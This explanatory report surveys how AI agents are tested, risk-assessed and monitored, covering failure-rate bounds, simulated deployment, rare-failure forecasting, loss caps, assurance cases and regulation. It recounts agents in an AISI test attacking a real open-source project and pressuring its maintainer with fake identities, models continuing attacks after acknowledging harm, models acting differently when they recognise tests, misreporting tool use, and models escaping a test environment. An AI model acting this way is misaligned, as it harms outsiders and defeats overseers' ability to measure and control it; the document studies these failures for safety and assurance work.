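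One way to detect changes in an agent after release is to keep a copy exactly as tested, give it a sample of live inputs, and compare its actions with those of the deployed agent. The comparison can show that the two have diverged, but not which is right. For example, a military agent that has changed its priorities may have responded sensibly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and either could lead to the same order.

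Parts that work separately may not work together, though testers also tend to assume they will. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) warn that agents behave differently in a chain than in isolation. Even without an attacker, three agents might produce supply, strike and surveillance plans that are each sound alone but assume different troop positions.

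Developers can test the assembled team of agents, but the number of possible teams grows quickly with the number of design choices. Ten choices with three options each allow 59,049 teams. About 15 well-chosen teams can include every pair of options, so testing them would reveal any failure caused by one or two choices, but nobody has shown that agents' failures are usually that simple. Each team also needs repeated runs because results vary. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported improvements smaller than the variation between runs.

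The last assumption is that a human supervisor can step in. Richard and colleagues leave remedies to later work but point out that supervisors who approve nearly everything have in effect handed the decision to the agent. A test with fresh, attentive supervisors could therefore overstate how much protection supervisors will give after months of routine approvals.

### A test that reached real people

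In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a test that went wrong in a way its designers had not expected. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. Seven models made 122 runs in total. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks so that it could measure the models' full ability.

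In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

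Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of Mythos 5's 43, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate for this test could be between about 10% and 36%. They were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found those messages and reused its accounts.

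The agents went out of scope partly because the task was hard and an error in some prompts made it look impossible to solve within the rules. But they also did so in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought it necessary. They also had open internet access, a risk that AISI had accepted with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

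The test was meant to measure hacking skill and did not check for attacks on outsiders. AISI learned of the attacks from a general security alarm about unusual network traffic. A count of failures would have missed them, because attacking a stranger's software project was not on the list of failures to count.

Test designers now face a conflict between realism and safety. Access to the open internet made AISI's test more realistic, but it also let the agents reach real people. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and checks that tasks can be solved within the rules. It is also adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. In a later post, AISI (2026) added that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A simulated internet is safer, but models might notice that it is simulated.

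### Replays, and models that recognise tests

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe a set of replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which AISI published in October. They took the summary of the log from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. In separate trials, they asked it about the situation directly.

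Once the summary contained about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when the summary contained all 16, the model continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still continued in 3 of 25. Five other models also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said attacking would do harm. For some of them, the gap between answers and actions depended on how the researchers worded the question. Asking a model what it would do is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behavior.

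Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios to test whether the incident was a one-time event. Each began with a hacking challenge on which earlier attempts had failed. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver | Main reason for stopping |
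|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

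The two zeros are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-5.5's 500 clean runs would give an upper bound of 0.6% if they were independent, but they consist of five runs in each of 100 scenarios. If runs in the same scenario always ended alike, the bound would be 3%. GPT-5.5 also stopped mainly because the attack was difficult, so its rate could be higher where the attack is easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because in 153 of its 200 runs, the model filled its context before the run reached the planned length, so nobody saw what it would have done later.

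Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility much more often that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test more often.

A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better than it would in use, while one that thinks its targets are simulated may behave worse. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result is hard to interpret.

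A model's claim that its surroundings are fake is not enough reason to dismiss its bad behaviour, because the claim may be wrong. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as simulated. When the researchers later asked it whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its responses cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a simulation, though many human programmers keep such files. In separate incidents that Anthropic investigated, testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

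### Simulating use before release

Tests that resemble ordinary use are harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. OpenAI then counts how often the replacements contain each kind of bad behaviour. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost all of the examples in conventional tests.

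In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared forecasts of how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When a behaviour's frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests on deliberately difficult prompts.

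For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change from the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation, because many behaviours changed little. The simulation was better mainly at predicting large changes, which matter most to someone deciding on a release. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do sums and presents this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers may be able to fix.

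Realistic tools matter even more when testing agents. OpenAI used 120,000 runs by its employees' coding agents to simulate the internal release of GPT-5.5, with a second language model simulating the tools. That model could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool results. With these aids, the simulated runs passed as real to a classifier 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Without them, the rate was 11.6%.

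The method still covers only the new model's next turn, although an agent's turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Everything before that turn comes from the older model. If a new booking agent tends to misread dates at the third step, a simulation that starts at the ninth will miss the error, because the older model has already read the date correctly. The method is also likely to miss rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

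### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A clean test contains more information if the tester can measure how close each case came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for single replies. For each prompt, they estimated the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Much of the risk came from a few prompts with the highest probabilities. As the number of prompts grew, those highest probabilities rose in a regular way. If only 1 prompt in $n$ has a probability above $Q(n)$, their method assumes that

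$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k},$$

and fits $C$ and $k$ to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1 in 100 each have at least a 0.01% chance of producing the harmful answer, and the single riskiest has a 0.1% chance. A test with one reply per prompt would almost certainly find no harmful answers. Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts lowers $-\ln Q$ by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, where $Q$ is the riskiest prompt's chance of producing the harmful answer. If each further tenfold increase in prompts lowers it by another quarter, it reaches 3.9 at 100,000 prompts, so the riskiest of those should produce the harmful answer about 2% of the time.

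When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, their forecasts of the worst prompt were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error. Jones and colleagues' method also gave useful forecasts of how often a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, though those answers may not match what the model would do as an agent.

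These results come from 2024 models, and the forecasts extended to at most a thousand times the scale of the test. The forecasts also depend on prompts in use coming from the same source as those in the test, which stops being true when customers change their habits or an attacker adapts.

Jones and colleagues' method loses much of its efficiency when applied to agents. They usually calculated the probability of a particular answer directly from the model's token probabilities. A booking agent's failure also depends on what the customer and the airline send back, so a tester would have to repeat whole runs to estimate its probability. Testing 100 scenarios 100 times each takes 10,000 runs, and the tester still can't measure probabilities much below 1% for any one scenario.

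### Searching for rare failures

Testers need far fewer runs if they start where a failure is likely. Suppose the airline's records show that payments time out in 1% of bookings, and the airline worries that the agent will then charge the card twice. Testers would need about 30,000 ordinary test bookings to see 300 timeouts. If they instead start 300 runs at the moment of a timeout and see no double charge, the upper bound on double charges is 1% of timeouts, or 1 in 10,000 bookings.

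This bound covers only double charges after a timeout, so the airline needs a separate test for every other danger it can think of. The starting points must also resemble situations the agent would reach on its own, including through its own mistakes. AISI's replays met that condition unusually well because they began from the log of a real incident, but for the same reason they can't show how often an agent gets into such a situation.

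Developers can test more aggressively by having software search for prompts or situations that make the model fail. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in use, and can miss common ones if it tries the wrong cases. A search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate, because the cases it tried are not a random sample of what customers will do.

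Forecasts can help testers decide how to search. Jones and colleagues had a fixed budget for generating attacks, which they could spend on many prompts from a cheaper model or fewer from a better one. Following their forecasts led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the risk uncovered by the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

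## How risk assessment and assurance are being adapted

An airline has to decide whether to let an agent take bookings even if tests can't establish how often it will fail. Organisations usually make such decisions through a risk assessment. An assessor lists what the system will do, estimates how likely each activity is to go wrong and how much harm would follow, adds safeguards where the risk is too high, and approves or rejects the system. For a web form that sells tickets, the list might have a dozen entries and still be accurate a year later.

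Assessors struggle to list everything an agent might do. Yao and colleagues' airline agent has only 13 tools, but ten tool calls can follow about 138 billion sequences, before counting the names, dates and amounts in each call. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) observes that this open-ended choice of actions makes agents harder to predict and test than ordinary software. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, many agents never get past the experimental stage because assessors won't authorise behaviour they can't describe or guarantee.

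Banks keep an inventory of their models that records each one's purpose, inputs, outputs and validation status. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, point out that an agent's entries can change while it runs. Its inputs include other agents' replies, its outputs include actions, and a supplier can update the underlying model without the bank changing anything. Lipsky (2026), in *Agentic risk management could arrive ‘sooner than we think’*, reports that models are capable enough but that banks lack the platforms and governance to run agents safely.

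Instead of reviewing every sequence, an assessor could identify the worst use of each tool and the pairs that are dangerous together, since thirteen tools form only 78 pairs. Ghosh and colleagues take a similar approach, assessing the risk of a whole system from the risks of its components and allowing for errors that compound. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* casts more doubt on this approach, because some failures arise only when agents interact and can't be traced to any one of them. A review of the tools would show that the booking agent could charge a card twice, but not how often it would do so after a timeout.

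### How developers handle the risks now

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams for about an hour each. The developers ranked five risks to their own product. They then chose one risk that their team had tried to reduce and diagrammed its causes, consequences and the safeguards against each.

Nineteen developers raised concerns about inaccuracy, which they expected to get worse as errors compounded over many turns, and 16 raised concerns about actions that nobody could explain or trace. Developers prioritized risks that threatened the product's success, such as poor performance or users' loss of trust. Safeguards had to compete with other work, and 22 developers said they added engineering costs. Fifteen described risks in components that they didn't control.

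Ten had trouble assessing the risks at all, often because they had no correct answers to compare their agents' outputs with. A developer of a legal agent said "there is almost no way to say that this is correct".

Many of the safeguards made the product less of an agent. Fifteen developers fixed some of their product's actions or responses in advance, eight restricted its tools, seven required a person to approve or revise its actions, and five gave it easier goals. One team replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries, and later turned the agent into a predefined workflow. The developers all worked at one company and had already dealt with such risks, so developers elsewhere may do less. The interviews also can't show how well the safeguards worked.

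*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, drew on a literature review and consultations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. It found a similar pattern, with most companies either using agents internally, where a person or program could check the output, or giving customers access only to tightly restricted agents.

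The framework does not require a complete list of actions because it traces how harm comes about. An assessor starts with a condition that makes failure more likely, such as several agents sharing one model, and follows it to a failure and then to its consequences. Safeguards can prevent the failure or limit the damage, and separate checks establish whether they work. The assessor then identifies who could put each safeguard in place. The framework covers only a selection of risks and safeguards, and the organisation chooses among them.

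### Narrowing what the agent may do

If an agent can do only a few things, an assessor can list them. In the framework's example, a contractor asks a company's assistant for a flight to Sydney for a conference. The assistant passes the request in plain text to a booking agent, which assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the assistant had to fill in a form instead, the booking agent would see that the departure airport and cabin class were blank and ask for them.

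The form prevents the agent from guessing, but it can't detect a wrong date in a field that is otherwise completed correctly. Narrowing what the agent can do therefore rules out some failures but doesn't show how often the remaining ones occur.

A restriction also has to hold when the model ignores it. Eight of the developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed worried that agents would break rules that existed only in their instructions. Software outside the model can enforce a rule more firmly, but someone has to check that the software works. Lorica (2026) argues in *The model may not be your biggest risk* that a mediocre model with broad permission to change things can be more dangerous than a stronger one in "a tight box". Lorica cites a test in which OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The testers had believed that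 the network was better isolated than it was. The case supports Lorica's concern with permissions and also shows why an assessor needs evidence that a restriction works. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends having testers take the model's place and try to get out of its environment.

Narrowing an agent's scope makes it less useful, a trade-off that 12 of the IBM developers described. Narrowing suits document processing and routine customer service, but not a general assistant, which is valuable because it can handle requests that nobody anticipated. The framework treats the assessment of such agents as an open problem.

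### Capping what a failure can cost

An assessor can limit the harm even when the failure rate is uncertain. If an agent makes $n$ runs a month, fails in a share $p$ of them and loses an average of $\bar{s}$ per failure, then

$$\text{expected monthly loss}=n\,p\,\bar{s}\le n\,p\,c,$$

where $c$ is the most that any one run can lose.

Suppose the booking agent makes 10,000 runs a month, and the airline knows only that its failure rate is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. On average, the agent will fail between one and 100 times a month. If the payment software limits the loss from each run to $500, and every failure costs the full amount, the expected monthly loss is between $500 and $50,000. The table shows how these figures change with the limit.

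| Most that one run can lose | Expected monthly loss at 1 failure in 10,000 | Expected monthly loss at 1 failure in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | $5,000 |
| $500 | $500 | $50,000 |
| $5,000 | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| No cap | No upper figure | No upper figure |

The assessor can set the cap but can only estimate the failure rate. Lowering the top of the estimated range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 test runs without a failure, under the 3/n rule, and only a sufficiently reliable agent would complete them. Lowering the cap from $500 to $50 also cuts the highest expected loss tenfold, and it requires no knowledge of the agent.

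Without a cap, an agent that rarely fails can still have a high expected loss. Suppose the agent fails only once a month, but one failure in 100 exposes customers' records and costs $10 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a month, twice the highest figure for the agent with a $500 cap. The airline would see a failure this expensive about once every eight years, so ordinary testing would not reveal it.

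A cap on payments has to apply to the whole run. If the software limits each payment to $500 but allows ten payments, the loss from one run can reach $5,000. The cap also doesn't prevent harms like leaked records or a missed funeral, which need separate restrictions.

Expected loss is an average, so it can also obscure the risk of a very bad month. If the airline's website changes its date format and every booking fails for a month, 10,000 failures at $500 each cost $5 million. If the airline noticed the problem and stopped the agent within a day, about 333 bookings would fail, costing about $167,000. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests hard limits on an agent's speed and total resource use, similar to the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange, though it acknowledges that such limits are difficult to set.

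Whether the cap is worth its cost still depends on the failure rate. Suppose another 2,000 customers a month want $2,000 trips, and the airline sends them to clerks at $12 each because the trips exceed the cap. The clerks cost $24,000 a month. If the agent took these bookings and lost the full fare whenever it failed, it would lose $400 a month at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and $40,000 at 1 in 100. Assuming the clerks make no mistakes, the cap saves money only if the failure rate is above 0.6%. An airline that can't measure the rate is paying for the cap as it would for insurance, to protect against the worst case.

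### Monitoring in use and reassessing after changes

Once the agent is in use, its bookings provide evidence that the airline could not have afforded to collect in tests. Three months without a failure would provide the 30,000 clean runs needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, as long as nothing important changes in that time and any failure would be noticed.

Monitoring detects large changes faster than small ones. If an update raises the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, failures go from one every three days to more than three a day, and the airline could notice within a few days. If the rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, failures go from one a month to one every three days, and the airline could take weeks to notice. Late complaints slow detection further, because a customer with a ticket for the wrong month may not notice until shortly before travelling.

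People can't check everything either, since reviewing 333 bookings a day at two minutes each would take one person about 11 hours. Checking a random 5% is manageable, but at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it would catch about one failure every two months. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that reviewers with too many requests start approving them by reflex. It recommends setting a maximum workload and planting known errors to see how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 60 of 100 planted errors, about 40% of similar real errors probably get through.

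Flehmig and colleagues propose giving operators fewer, better alerts. Their monitor would flag inputs unlike those the agent learned from, then show the operator enough of the agent's internal workings to judge whether the agent was adapting or failing. The proposal is conceptual, and the monitor would miss an ordinary request that the agent misread.

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose automating reassessment by making the bank's inventory part of the control system. An agent could run only while its inventory entry was valid. A new model version, a marked change in the agent's reasoning or a failure in another agent it relied on could change the agent's status without waiting for a human review. In a simulation with 17 agents, one agent's failure blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running.

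That result follows from the design, because the software blocks whatever the inventory lists as dependent. It would not block an agent whose dependency nobody had recorded, such as one that happened to read the same file as another agent. The method also detects changes by comparing an agent's written reasoning with samples from its validation, and that reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions. Such alarms are also sensitive to their settings. In the simulation, a common way of setting the threshold flagged about 90% of the healthy agents in the highest risk tier, and a better-matched procedure fixed this.

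### Written assurance cases

An assessor can conclude little from a test result without knowing which version was tested and what the test left out. An assurance case provides that context in a written argument that states a claim about a system, the evidence for the claim and the assumptions that connect them. For the booking agent, the claim might be that it charges the wrong amount in fewer than 1 in 1,000 domestic bookings. The evidence might be 3,000 error-free test runs, and the assumptions would include an unchanged model, an unchanged payment system and customers like those in the test.

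Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that assurance cases remain one of the best tools available, but that agents strain the three things these cases have relied on: a fairly stable system, fairly stable evidence, and people managing the changes. An agent's model, instructions and tools can all change quickly, and an AI system may have selected or summarised the evidence.

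Dykstra would therefore add a register of what nobody has tested or explained, with a named person responsible for each entry and a consequence for each. If the airline had never tested bookings for unaccompanied children, the register would list that gap and the agent would pass those bookings to a clerk. Dykstra acknowledges that the register can't include dangers nobody has thought of.

The agent also shouldn't produce the evidence for its own safety. If a coding agent writes a repair, writes the tests for it and declares the results sufficient, its approval adds little assurance. Dykstra recommends checks that the agent can't alter, and warns that two models with the same instructions and data repeat a check without making it much more independent. In practice, developers often lack more independent checks. Seventeen of the 35 developers Lee and colleagues interviewed worried that their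 safeguards were inconsistent, often because the safeguards relied on language models.

Dykstra proposes measuring whether an assurance case is still working by checking whether an auditor can trace each claim to evidence, assumptions and a responsible person, and by timing how long the organisation takes to recognise that a claim no longer holds. Auditors can measure this delay by deliberately changing something. If the supplier replaces the booking agent's model and the airline notices 15 days later, the agent will have taken about 5,000 bookings under an assurance argument that no longer applied. Dykstra illustrates the measures only with three imagined systems, so it is unknown how much they would reduce failures.

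### Whether to deploy while the evidence is weak

People who agree that agents are hard to predict still disagree about what to do first. Lorica recommends deciding what an agent may access before considering how capable it is. The capped-loss calculation supports this approach for harms that software can limit, because the limit holds whatever the failure rate. The approach helps less when an organisation needs an agent with wide permissions.

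Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants companies to treat a model like a powerful insider who may make mistakes or be working for someone else. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports seven rules he set out in October 2026 under the motto "Trust the model the least". *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'* (Free Press Journal) lists measures including an emergency stop, activity logs that nobody can alter, independent audits and disclosure of security failures. *Why AI agents are like staff you can’t trust* (Mannix, 2026) similarly argues that risk managers need to become more adversarial.

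Comparing agents to staff is useful because organisations already know how to divide responsibilities and limit what one employee can approve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* considers going further, either by giving an agent more freedom as evidence about it accumulates, as with an apprentice, or by approving each of its plans instead of the agent itself. But it notes that nobody can sanction an agent or hold it accountable. Dykstra adds that agents work faster than reviews designed for people, that outsiders can use the text agents read to steer them, and that agents sound equally sure whether or not they are right. A thousand copies of one agent can also make the same mistake on the same day, which rarely happens with a thousand employees. Nadella's version avoids some of these objections because it doesn't depend on trust, but an emergency stop helps only if someone uses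 it before the agent does something irreversible, such as buying a nonrefundable ticket.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on what happens after something goes wrong. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against its risks. They are writing about society as a whole, but an airline could apply the same idea by making refunds quick and keeping enough clerks to take over when the agent is switched off. Like a cap, such measures reduce the harm from failures without requiring anyone to predict them, though they can't make a customer's leaked travel plans private again.

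The most cautious position is to delay deploying an agent until the evidence improves. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote with three colleagues, recommends that agents meet reliability thresholds, set according to their use, before they leave a test environment. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be helpful when a person checks its work but unacceptable when its output takes effect immediately. For critical infrastructure, the response sets the same threshold as the Princeton essay described earlier, and it stated in March 2026 that no agent came close to meeting that threshold.

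Delaying deployment makes it harder to learn about rare failures, because the best evidence about them comes from use. An airline that waits for proof of a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 may never get it from tests. The airline can instead use the agent only for checked work, with clerks approving the bookings it proposes, and count how often they have to correct it. That count will be too low if the clerks stop paying attention, which is another reason to plant known errors.

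### What governments and official bodies ask for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, gave agents much more attention than the first edition did. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the report found that agents' failures pose distinctive risks because people have fewer chances to intervene, and that interactions between agents add to the risks. The report informs governments but is not binding. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agents in 2026, and the Australian Signals Directorate issued guidance with foreign intelligence partners.

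In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a consultation on the security of agents, which gathered evidence but imposed no duties. NIST described the risks as attacks, planted backdoors, and models that do damage although nobody has tampered with them. It asked how to assess a particular agent, restrict its surroundings and undo its actions. Princeton University focused its response on the damage that untampered models do. It gave the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts, and argued that such inconsistency is a security problem as well as a source of legal liability. It asked NIST to standardise reliability tests of the kind that Rabanser and colleagues ran, and advised organisations to re-evaluate agents regularly.

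As Flehmig and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk systems after they go on the market but leaves the choice of technique open. The law classifies systems mainly by their use, so an agent that screens job applicants would fall under the high-risk rules, but one that books tickets probably would not. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

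The newest American commitments apply to companies, not to particular agents. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadlines implement an accord that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes as voluntary in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.
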